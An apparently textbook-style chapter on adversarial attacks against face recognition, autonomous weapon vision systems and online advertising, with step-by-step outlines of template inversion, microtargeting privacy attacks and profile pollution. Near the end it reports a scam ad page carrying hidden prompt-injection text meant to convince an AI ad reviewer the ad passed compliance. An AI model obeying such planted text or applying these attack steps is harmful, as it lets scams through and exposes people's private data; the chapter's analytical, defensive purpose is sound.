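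A patch at 9 metres covers one thirty-sixth as many pixels as it does at 1.5 metres, so fine parts of the pattern blur together. A flat patch also looks half as wide when it is turned 60 degrees from the camera. Patterned clothes reduce the problem with angle by surrounding the body, but the shirt and trousers were still least effective from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern.

Designers try to prepare for such changes by optimising a pattern over many simulated views. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, argue that evaluations should then measure a patch's "operational envelope", which they define as

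E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}

where θ is a combination of conditions such as distance and camera angle, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under them. They tested objects and road scenes rather than surveillance of people, and found that a patch that worked from one view often failed outside a narrow range. Pasting a patch into flat images could also greatly overestimate its success from close, slanted views.

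An attacker rarely knows which model is behind the camera. In simulation, adversarial clothing for visible-light and thermal cameras that was designed against one detector fooled that detector every time, but fooled another only 1 percent of the time. Clothing designed against several detectors at once fooled four others 76 to 99 percent of the time. The camera can matter more than the model. According to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), attacks on face recognition in visible light transfer poorly to systems that use near-infrared light.

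A surveillance camera also captures many frames of the same person, so clothing with a high success rate on single photographs can still be poor protection. If the clothing works on 79 percent of frames and the frames are independent, the wearer stays hidden through ten frames only 9 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher because neighbouring frames are similar, and an operator who wants few false alarms may ignore a single detection.

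The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes textured 3D shapes worn on the face that got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that physical attacks often must be specially made or designed for one person, which makes them more practical for a determined intruder than for large numbers of people.

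### What a stolen template reveals

Someone who steals a template may be able to rebuild an approximate face from it, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Suppose a thief has Anna's template v and can run the recognizer R that produced it.

1. Collect photographs of other people and run them through R to get a vector for each.
2. Train a second model to take a vector and produce the matching photograph.
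3. Penalise it whenever R gives the produced face a different vector from the one it started with.
4. Give it Anna's template.

The attack produces a face x for which cos(R(x), v) is high. The hair or background may be wrong, because a good recognizer ignores them, but the face can still resemble Anna or match her template. Unlike model inversion, this attack starts from one person's stored record.

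Websites avoid a similar problem by storing only a hash of each password. Changing one character of the password changes the hash completely, but this works because people type exactly the same password each time. Two photographs of Anna never produce exactly the same vector, so the system needs templates that it can compare for closeness. The thief needs to make the same comparison to tell whether a reconstruction is getting closer to her face.

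After a breach, an operator can change its recognizer or scramble its templates with a new secret key, so that the old templates no longer work in that system. But people can't change their faces as they would a password. A thief who has reconstructed someone's face from a stolen template can run the picture through the new recognizer or search for that person in other photo collections.

An attacker who steals templates could therefore impersonate users, turning a privacy compromise into an integrity violation. Sharif and colleagues note that anti-spoofing checks can detect someone who uses a reconstructed image to impersonate a user. The masks in the survey show that such checks can fail, but not that anyone has stolen a template and used it to get past them.

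Thieves can often steal face images directly instead of reconstructing them from templates. In 2019, hackers attacked the network of Perceptics, a subcontractor in a face recognition trial run by US Customs and Border Protection. Perceptics had copied images of travellers to its own network without the agency's permission. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2020 that the attack had compromised about 184,000 images, at least 19 of which appeared on the dark web. This was an ordinary break-in, not an attack on a model, and the hackers took the photographs themselves, so better protection of templates would not have helped. People who carry out surveillance can also expose footage by using other people's models. Anthropic says, for example, that a Chinese laboratory relayed surveillance data to Claude.

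### When the attacker is a protester

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) object to the assumption that whoever attacks a system is in the wrong. Employers, landlords, police forces and governments use face recognition on people who often can't refuse it. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

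Some attacks on machine learning could do good. Someone might use membership inference to find out whether a face recognition company holds their picture, and then take the company to court. A photographer might alter pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the people in them. If a lender's model is secret, extracting it may be one of the few ways to check whether it discriminates by race.

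The main worry is an arms race. Protesters wear masks, so the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to adversarial clothing, and the state makes its models more robust. The protesters then try adversarial glasses, and the state identifies people by their walk or their irises instead of their faces. Each defence is a reasonable response to the last attack, yet the protesters end up under more invasive surveillance than before.

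Weak recognizers aren't necessarily good for dissidents, even though the argument about the word "attacker" seems right. Sharif and colleagues count a dodge as successful when the recognizer identifies the wearer as someone else, so a protester's glasses could send the police to an innocent person's home. A high confidence threshold makes this less likely, but the protester doesn't set it. A women's shelter that uses face recognition to keep out a violent ex-husband also needs a system that resists impersonation.

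Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors refuse to harden systems for governments that abuse them, follow the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and build in features that make abuse harder. They admit that voluntary measures have had limited success against the spyware industry. They also propose mandatory features that log how customers use a system and what attacks it faces, to expose abuse. This could backfire, because an abusive state that could read the log would have a list of people who had tried to avoid its cameras.

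### Fawkes

Fawkes, a free program introduced in *Fawkes* (2020), lets people alter photographs before they post them. The woman who alters her pictures to spoil a firm's face database would use a tool like this. As *Oriole* (2021) explains, Fawkes picks a target very different from the user and makes changes that people barely notice but that greatly alter the photograph's features. In simplified form, it looks for a change δ to her photograph x that minimises

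‖F(x + δ) − F(t)‖

while keeping δ too small to notice. Here F turns a photograph into features and t is a picture of someone else. A firm that trains on the altered pictures learns to associate her name with the wrong features. When a camera later takes an unaltered photograph of her, its features are far from those the firm has stored under her name.

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested two tools that alter photos to fool face recognition: Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey. They concluded that both give users a false sense of security. A user alters a picture once, before a firm copies it, and that picture must then fool every current and future recognizer. The firm can train a model to resist the alterations or wait for better technology.

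If each year brings a 20 percent chance that someone builds a recognizer that defeats the alterations, the chance that they still work is 33 percent after five years and 11 percent after ten. The user can download a new version of Fawkes, but it can't change the pictures that the firm already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race, because one successful recognizer permanently removes the protection of the old pictures.

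This seems to rule out Fawkes as lasting protection. It also weakens the arms race that Albert and colleagues describe, because police can keep recordings of a protest. Glasses that fool today's recognizer may fail when someone analyses the same footage in five years. A mask that covers most of the face is safer in this respect, because the camera never records what is underneath.

### Does publishing an attack help the watched or the watcher?

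Both the people being watched and those watching them can read a published attack, so its effect depends largely on who can respond to it. When people alter their photographs to avoid face recognition, the watcher can always respond afterward. A firm can also download Fawkes, a tool that makes these alterations, apply it to photographs of people it can already identify, and train its model on the results.

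The wearer of adversarial clothing can respond too. The researchers who tested the shirt and trousers also tried a detector hardened by adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples with correct labels. Clothes designed against an undefended detector fooled the hardened one only 5 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 65 percent when the researchers included the hardened detector in the design process. But they had access to that detector, and a police force has no reason to give protesters access to its own. The police can privately test published patterns on their cameras, while a protester may not know her shirt has failed until they arrive. Published designs therefore probably help competent surveillance operators more than the people they watch.

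A funder's motives are a poor guide to which side will benefit from the research. Albert and colleagues criticise DARPA, the US military's research agency, for seeking machine learning that is "incapable of being deceived" without asking who might need to deceive it. Yet DARPA's GARD programme, which funded research on resisting deception, also helped pay for Fawkes.

Publishing evidence of a weakness can help people under surveillance even when the attack itself doesn't. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave people who relied on Fawkes a reason to stop posting pictures they would not want a firm to identify. A defendant could cite the impersonation experiments to challenge a match, and a city council could cite them when deciding whether its police should use face recognition. Several American cities had already banned their police from using it by the time Albert and colleagues wrote, and those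 bans apply even if the technology improves.

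## Autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

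The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly defines autonomous weapons in its 2021 position as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention." The ICRC adds that the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

The same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to approve each strike, which would make them semi-autonomous in practice. Some analysts think that Turkish Kargu-2 drones chose their own targets in Libya, but the manufacturer denies it. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, first used in February 2025, as autonomous. Such claims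 are hard to check from outside because a strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

The American definition has been stable so far. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 directive kept the 2012 wording. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, and officials were still revising the directive that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article based on a Washington Post report. No new version appears to have been published by early December.

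### What the weapon learns from data

Suppose an army sends a drone to find tanks. A detector draws boxes around possible vehicles in each video frame, and a classifier decides whether each box contains a tank, a truck or a bus. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the drone follows the same vehicle when it turns or passes behind a tree. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone may also need to work out its position by comparing the ground below with stored images. Machine learning can do all four jobs, and an attacker could target any of them.

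A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. Just Security points out that Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Because it looked for radar signals, a painted pattern would not have stopped it, though switching off the radar might have.

### Patches seen from the air

Printed patches can hide a person from a surveillance camera, and researchers have tested similar patches on aerial images. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) applied patches to large military assets in drone footage and found that a patch covering only a small part of an object could hide the whole object from a detector. They called patches a realistic alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to stretch over a plane or a ship.

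In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) placed physical patches on or beside cars and filmed the cars from above. The patches made the object detector significantly less effective. The researchers warned that light, weather and distance make such attacks harder, especially against satellites.

Distance is a serious obstacle to patch attacks. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 2,450 pixels if each pixel shows 10 centimetres of ground, but only about 270 at 30 centimetres, the resolution of a sharp commercial satellite image. A patch over a tenth of the tank would be 27 pixels in the satellite image, which leaves little room for a pattern. A drone's camera captures far more detail on the final approach, but the view also changes quickly.

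These experiments are good evidence that aerial detectors share the weaknesses of other image models, but weak evidence about weapons, because the researchers chose the detectors and knew how they worked. DARPA has funded two programmes relevant to whether such attacks would work on real weapons.

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) began in 2019 and mainly produced tools for testing defences. One was Armory, a platform for running the same attacks against different defences and comparing the results. Another was APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Braunegg and colleagues (2020), who created it, found that it was hard to keep patches effective in uncontrolled settings, though some still made detectors report objects that weren't there. They also found that software could often flag the patches as anomalies, but neither finding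 came from tests on a weapon.

The later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to fill that gap by building a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. Its findings would be much more informative than another test on a public detector, but they will probably be classified because they would show how to defeat American weapons.

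### Tyres, wooden launchers and jamming

From 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane. This is probably the best-known case of wartime camouflage against machine vision, but the explanation comes from an official who gave no figures for how well the tyres work.

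Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, hit some bombers that had tyres on their wings. According to Just Security, operators picked the final targets on their screens. The drones could also identify targets with onboard vision and keep flying after losing the radio signal. Because operators were involved, footage of the burning bombers can't show how the software alone would have performed against bombers with tyres on their wings.

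The evidence for ordinary decoys is better. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. The number came from Ukrainian officials, who had reason to publicize a success. Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed on their positions, so the decoys seem to have fooled people.

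For an enemy, a good wooden decoy launcher has an advantage over an adversarial patch because it fools almost any model, as well as the operator who checks the model's answer. A patch exploits a peculiarity of some models and may stop working after an update. If 80 of the 100 launchers in an area are wooden and nobody can tell them apart, four out of five missiles are wasted, whichever software chose the targets.

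Jamming is also simple and has been used for much longer. Watling and Reynolds of the British research institute RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and they attributed much of this to Russian electronic warfare. An army that can bring down drones this way has little reason to study their neural networks.

Jamming is one of the main reasons to make drones autonomous, because jamming the radio link won't stop a drone that can finish its mission without an operator. The enemy then has to disrupt its navigation, shoot it down or deceive its sensors. Attacks on machine vision could therefore become more attractive as jamming becomes less effective, although decoys would still be the obvious thing to try first.

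### The stolen vision system

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation that used Claude to rebuild its malware, also sought drone technology. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a company that builds military drones. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi to send malware to guests' devices, and the people it was looking for included drone manufacturers.

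The group's most relevant theft was a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, containing the code and tools engineers use to build products around the system. The group spent several days reverse-engineering the kit and learned the product's architecture, hardware parts list and dependence on particular suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Anthropic adds that the group seemed especially interested in software for drone control and AI vision.

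Anthropic's list doesn't include model weights, so on this account the group gained gray-box knowledge of the system rather than white-box access. The information about suppliers may be just as useful, because it shows which companies to attack next and perhaps which other drones contain the same parts. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone used the stolen material to deceive a drone.

An enemy could also get the weights from a drone recovered on the battlefield. A drone that must work without a radio link has to carry its model on board, and some drones crash or fail to explode. If the enemy's engineers can read the weights, they have white-box access and don't need a surrogate model.

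Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms, which might erase or encrypt the weights. But if a captured drone's vision system still runs, its captors have unlimited black-box access to it, as Yang and colleagues had to the antivirus products they tested.

### Could one attack disable a fleet?

If a thousand drones run the same model, they will all produce the same output for the same image, so they share any weakness in the model. Any shared component makes this kind of correlated failure possible. Military plans may increase the danger. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new American command should begin operating by October 2027. Its mission includes building unmanned forces quickly, cheaply and at scale, and the cheapest way to build many drones is usually to copy one design.

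The component that drones share may be outside the drones themselves. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the weapon now includes the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. If an attacker corrupts that software, drones with different vision models could all receive the same wrong target. *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019) warned of such chain reactions where several models rely on one another for decisions.

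A pattern on a tank protects only the tanks that carry it, at the distances and angles where it works, and the drones can still find everything else. To stop the whole fleet of drones at once, an attacker would have to reach the drones, for example with a backdoor in the model or a malicious update. A malicious update would be an ordinary break-in, and it could ground the fleet without involving machine learning.

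Several things make even the more modest attack difficult, though none of them is a complete answer.

- More than one sensor: a pattern made for an ordinary camera may do nothing to a thermal camera or radar. But the clothing tested on five volunteers often fooled detectors that combined visible and thermal images, so a second sensor is no guarantee.
- Frequent updates: a new model can make a captured copy out of date. If the developer trains it on much the same images, though, it may learn the same faint patterns, and the old attack may transfer.
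- Secrecy: an enemy who doesn't know the model has to guess or use a surrogate. This protection weakens each time a drone comes down intact.
- Human approval: an operator can reject a bus that the model has labeled a tank. The operator can't approve a strike on a tank that the model never noticed.

Human approval therefore does more to protect civilians than to keep the fleet useful. It also depends on the operator having time to look at each target. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each drone proposes a target every two minutes, the operator has six seconds per decision.

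There seems to be no public case of an adversarial example disabling a fleet of weapons. A more plausible danger is that an enemy captures a few drones and learns which disguises work. If the whole fleet uses the same model, it gradually becomes less effective against that enemy until somebody notices and retrains the model.

### Can testing and human judgment contain the risk?

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its deputy director for arms, Verity Coyle, told reporters in September 2026 that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, increasing harm to civilians and reducing accountability. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately predict.

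Adversarial examples strengthen both organisations' cases, though neither case depends on them. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a commander can't be confident that a weapon will do this if an enemy can secretly redirect it. If a disguise hides a tank, the attacker loses a drone and no civilian is worse off. Mistaking a bus for a tank is more serious, because people on the bus may die, and it may be impossible to tell whether the enemy caused the mistake.

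Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the directive before its 2023 update, defended it as "a very responsible approach" in an interview quoted in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks.

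The 2023 text requires weapons to work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. Weapons that use AI must also be resilient to "adversarial attacks and spoofing". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator.

These requirements are sensible, and meeting them would address much of the objection, but it is hard to show that a weapon meets them. A test can only include attacks that somebody has thought of, and new methods have sharply raised success rates against commercial image models that had resisted older ones. A fleet also needs updates quickly when an enemy finds a weakness, but a substantial change to the algorithms can require a new senior review. Skipping that review could put an untested model into every drone at once.

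US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the new directive sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the present rules work because the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through review (DefenseScoop, 2026).

WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a government audit that surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. Such monitoring is how an army would discover that an enemy had found a disguise that fools its systems. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and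 some were not weapons.

Human oversight is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes April 2026 targeting guidance that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Adevărul reports that at United Nations talks in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia got several provisions removed from draft international rules. One would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and safely, and another would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

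## Advertising

Advertising systems make far more decisions than weapons do, because they choose an advertisement almost every time someone opens a web page. The website (the publisher) offers its ad space through an ad exchange, which auctions it to advertisers while the page loads.

*Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) describes how an ad exchange builds an interest profile of each visitor. Many websites carry the exchange's tracking code, which reports each visit along with a cookie, an identifier stored in the visitor's browser. The exchange uses these reports to sort visitors into categories, such as people interested in action films. In behavioural targeting, advertisers bid to show ads to everyone in a category. In re-marketing, they bid to show ads to people who have visited their own site, such as someone who asked for an insurance quote and left without buying.

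Another model predicts how likely the visitor is to click. If advertisers pay only for clicks, an exchange can compare their bids by the income it expects from a thousand showings:

1,000 × bid per click × probability of a click

If an advertiser bids $2 per click and its ad has a 0.5 percent chance of being clicked, the expected revenue is $10 per thousand impressions. An advertiser that bids $1 per click on an ad with a 2 percent chance would bring in $20, so it wins the auction.

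Before a campaign starts, the platform reviews the advertisement for scams and other banned content. A visitor's ad blocker may try to recognise advertisements and hide them.

### Learning a secret from a campaign report

In 2010 Facebook promised its users that it gave advertisers no personal information about them. But it used private profile details to decide who would see an advertisement, and it told advertisers how many people had seen it. *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (Korolova, 2011) showed how an attacker could combine these two features. One test targeted a friend who had hidden her age from everyone.

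1. Choose criteria that only the victim meets. The friend was the only person at her workplace who had gone to her college.
2. Create identical advertisements that differ in one further criterion. Korolova made five, for ages 33 to 37.
3. Bid high enough to win the auctions.
4. Check which advertisement anyone saw. Only the one for 35-year-olds had any views, and the friend was 35.

This cost a few cents. The same method correctly revealed the sexual orientation of a woman who was not connected to Korolova and had shared it only with her friends. Neither woman had to click on anything. The result resembles attribute inference, but Facebook's system looked up the answer in the profile instead of predicting it, so the answer was as reliable as the profile.

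A second attack can reveal facts that aren't in the profile. The attacker shows one colleague an advertisement for marriage counselling and waits for a click. Suppose 10 percent of people with marital problems would click, and 0.5 percent of other people would. A click then multiplies the odds that the colleague has marital problems by 20. Korolova tested this method only on harmless topics, such as whether someone was hiring.

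A week after Korolova reported the problem, Facebook began suggesting a broader audience to any advertiser whose criteria matched fewer than about 20 people. Korolova thought an attacker could get round this by creating more than 20 fake accounts with the victim's known details, though she didn't test it. She suggested matching advertisements only to public information, which would stop the first attack but make Facebook's targeting less valuable to advertisers.

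Her doubts about the fix were justified. In 2018 Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that newer Facebook tools could again be used to violate users' privacy and reach chosen individuals. *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) showed that an advertiser could still reach exactly one person without using contact details.

### Phone numbers from audience counts

Facebook later let advertisers upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and advertise to the matching accounts. *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, 2018) reported that this tool could reveal a user's phone number to an advertiser who knew their email address. Facebook rounded the audience sizes it showed to advertisers and counted each person once, even if several lists included them.

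Suppose the tool rounds audience sizes to the nearest ten. In a simplified version of the attack, the attacker builds an audience of 115 people from Anna's email address and those of 114 strangers from another country. The tool shows 120. The attacker then excludes everyone on a list of all local phone numbers that start with 2. If the tool now shows 110, Anna's number must start with 2, because the strangers' foreign numbers can't be on the list. Testing all ten values for each digit of a seven-digit number takes 70 lists, whereas testing every possible number would take 10 million tests.

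Venkatadri and colleagues found the phone numbers of 11 of 14 volunteers in Boston and all eight in France. Finding each number took less than 20 minutes once the lists were ready, although uploading the French lists took a week. Of the three volunteers whose numbers they didn't find, one had never given Facebook a number and the other two had given more than one. In another test, the researchers identified the phone numbers of nine of the 10 people they expected to find among the visitors to a website.

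Attackers didn't have to pay or run an advertisement, and the victims couldn't detect the attacks. A minimum audience size gave little protection, because an attacker could reach it by adding strangers from public voter records. Adding random noise to the counts would also have been a weak defense. If the noise took one of 20 equally likely values, an attacker could tell two audiences apart with 99 percent confidence after about 45 queries for each.

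Venkatadri and colleagues proposed counting contact details instead of people. A person's email address and phone number would then be separate entries, so excluding the phone number would leave the email address in the count. Facebook adopted a variant of this fix.

### What advertisements reveal about their audience

An attacker can also learn about people from the advertisements they receive, without running an advertising campaign. *Betrayed by Your Ads* (2012) showed that someone who sees a small portion of a person's targeted advertisements can reconstruct much of that person's interest profile.

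Language models make such inferences much cheaper. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, 2025) studied over 435,000 advertisements that 891 Facebook users had seen. From these ads, ordinary language models inferred the users' party preference, employment status and education more accurately than guesses based on census data. The models did at least as well as human judges, for less than 0.5% of the cost.

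A guess about any one person may be unreliable, but the leak is hard to fix because it comes from the targeting itself. Even if a platform forbids advertisers to target people by political party, a model that learns who responds to each advertisement may still show different advertisements to supporters of different parties. A malicious browser extension could record those advertisements and pass them to a language model, and the platform would see nothing unusual.

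### Polluting a profile for profit

Publishers earn more when advertisers will pay more to reach their visitors. Meng and colleagues showed how a dishonest publisher could make its visitors look more valuable.

1. The publisher finds pages on a well-paid subject, such as health, that carry the exchange's tracking code.
2. When someone visits the publisher's site, it loads those pages invisibly in the visitor's browser.
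3. The exchange records these as real visits and updates the person's profile.
4. When the visitor opens another page on the site, health advertisers bid for the space. The publisher typically keeps 68 percent of the price.

Meng and colleagues avoided deceiving real visitors by replaying a week of 619 people's browsing through automated browsers. They recorded the advertisements that Google's DoubleClick exchange delivered. On their own test site, false visits to one re-marketing advertiser raised the share of re-marketing advertisements from about 2 to 56 percent. They then estimated the effect on 19 existing websites.

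| Type of false signal | Average change in estimated revenue |
|---|---|
| Interest in a category | +2.3% |
| Visit to a re-marketing advertiser | +29.6% |
| Both | +33.9% |

False interests changed revenue little on average, and by no more than about 5 percent either way on almost 80 percent of the sites. The combined attack more than doubled estimated revenue on one sports site but had no useful effect on a few others, possibly because those publishers accepted only certain kinds of advertisement. All these figures rely on a public price index for each category of advertisement, not on what advertisers paid. They also don't allow for advertisers lowering their bids after finding that the new visitors never bought anything.

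The false interests follow the visitor to other websites, where they may lead to irrelevant or embarrassing advertisements. The false interests still affected advertisements at the end of the 50-hour test. Meng and colleagues suggest that they could also alter video recommendations if Google used the same profile for advertisements and recommendations. An attack on one system could then affect the other through the shared profile.

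An exchange could check that an advertiser's tracking code is running on that advertiser's own site. It could also delay updating a profile after new visits, but honest advertisers want to reach people who are still thinking about a purchase.

Attackers can also use false profiles against advertisers. In *AdBudgetKiller*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2018) created browsing profiles that attracted chosen advertisers and drained up to $155.89 from their budgets within an hour. Such an attack could use up a small business's daily budget of $150 and keep it out of the auction until the next day, which would benefit a competitor.

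### AdNauseam

AdNauseam is a free browser extension that hides advertisements and simulates clicks on them in the background, so the user appears interested in everything. Its makers intend it as a protest against tracking. Google removed it from the Chrome extension store in January 2017.

The method resembles profile pollution, and in both cases advertisers may pay for attention they didn't get. But a dishonest publisher deceives its visitors to make money, while AdNauseam users choose to distort their own profiles. Like people who alter their photographs to confuse face recognition, they attack a system to protect their privacy.

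The extension could also weaken Korolova's second attack. If it clicks on the counselling advertisement whether or not the user has marital problems, the click is no longer evidence of them. An attacker who doesn't know about the extension might still draw the wrong conclusion. The protest depends on the ad network accepting the clicks. If the network recognises them as automatic and discards them, the profile stays accurate and advertisers don't pay for them.

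### Why an ad blocker has to resist two kinds of attack

Traditional ad blockers compare a page's code with lists of known advertisements, and publishers respond by changing the code. Facebook, for example, repeatedly disguised the code behind the word "Sponsored". Visual ad blockers instead examine the page as it appears on the screen. They were meant to end this contest, because a publisher can't easily change how an advertisement looks without putting off customers.

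*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) showed that changes too small for people to notice could fool seven visual classifiers. An ad network could alter its advertisements, or a publisher could cover the whole page with a nearly transparent pattern. One such pattern hid every advertisement in 20 test screenshots from the classifier. Almost all the evasion attacks succeeded every time, and the least successful worked 95 percent of the time. The classifier that examined whole pages was the researchers' own imitation of an unreleased product, and it missed six of 30 advertisements even without an attack.

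Attackers can also make the blocker hide ordinary content. Tramèr and colleagues made a harmless-looking page footer that the blocker classified as an advertisement on 19 of 20 pages. If the footer vanished, a publisher's code could detect that the visitor was using a blocker and refuse to show the article. A malicious Facebook user could also post a picture that made the blocker hide someone else's post, because the model uses the whole page to locate each advertisement.

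These two kinds of attack limit what a developer can achieve by adjusting the blocker's threshold. Suppose the blocker gives advertisements a score of 0.9 and articles a score of 0.1, and hides anything above 0.5. An attacker who can move any score by 0.45 can lower an advertisement to 0.45, so that it stays visible, or raise an article to 0.55, so that it disappears. A threshold of 0.4 would catch the altered advertisement but still hide the altered article, while a threshold of 0.6 would have the opposite problem. If s is the largest change an attacker can make, a threshold t resists both attacks only if

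0.1 + s < t < 0.9 − s

No threshold can do this once s reaches 0.4. The developer would have to make the scores themselves harder to change.

The attackers also have advantages over the blocker. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so a publisher can download it, get white-box access and take its time preparing an attack, while the blocker has to examine each page almost immediately.

Gilmer and colleagues challenged researchers to name a realistic attacker who must start from a given image and change it imperceptibly. Tramèr and colleagues reasonably answer that an ad network has to show a particular advertisement without spoiling it for customers. But Facebook used simpler methods that didn't need adversarial examples. It disguised real advertisements, and it also put hidden advertising labels in ordinary posts so that blockers would remove those posts by mistake.

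### Hidden text for the reviewer

Scammers have to get their advertisements past the platform's review. In March 2026 Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described a web page that sold "military glasses" using a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained a prompt injection aimed at an automated reviewer, hidden text meant to persuade a language model that the advertisement had already passed a compliance check.

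Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it is the first known real case of its kind. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" but says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. The page is therefore good evidence that scammers are trying this method, but not that it works.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) studied hidden prompts on web pages more generally. Smaller models that read pages as plain text obeyed the prompts up to 8 percent of the time, and keeping more of the page's structure reduced the rate. If an ad reviewer were fooled 8 percent of the time, a scammer who submitted 50 pages would have a 98 percent chance of getting at least one approved, assuming independent results. The platform might, however, close the scammer's account after the first few attempts.

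### Small errors that add up

At $2 per thousand showings, one badly targeted advertisement wastes a fifth of a cent. But a publisher that earns this rate on 10 million showings a month makes $20,000, and a 30 percent gain from profile pollution would add $6,000. Even a 2 percent gain would add $400 every month, although such a small improvement would hardly matter to someone trying to get one malicious file past a scanner.

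Nobody is likely to investigate one odd advertisement, so an exchange has to look for patterns, such as a publisher with unusually high earnings per visitor. But the exchange has mixed incentives because it keeps part of each payment, so profile pollution also raises its income until advertisers notice they are paying to reach the wrong people.

The theft of private information is different because a single success can do serious harm. Korolova's campaigns cost only a few cents, but someone who used one to expose a person's sexual orientation could cause that person to lose their job or family.
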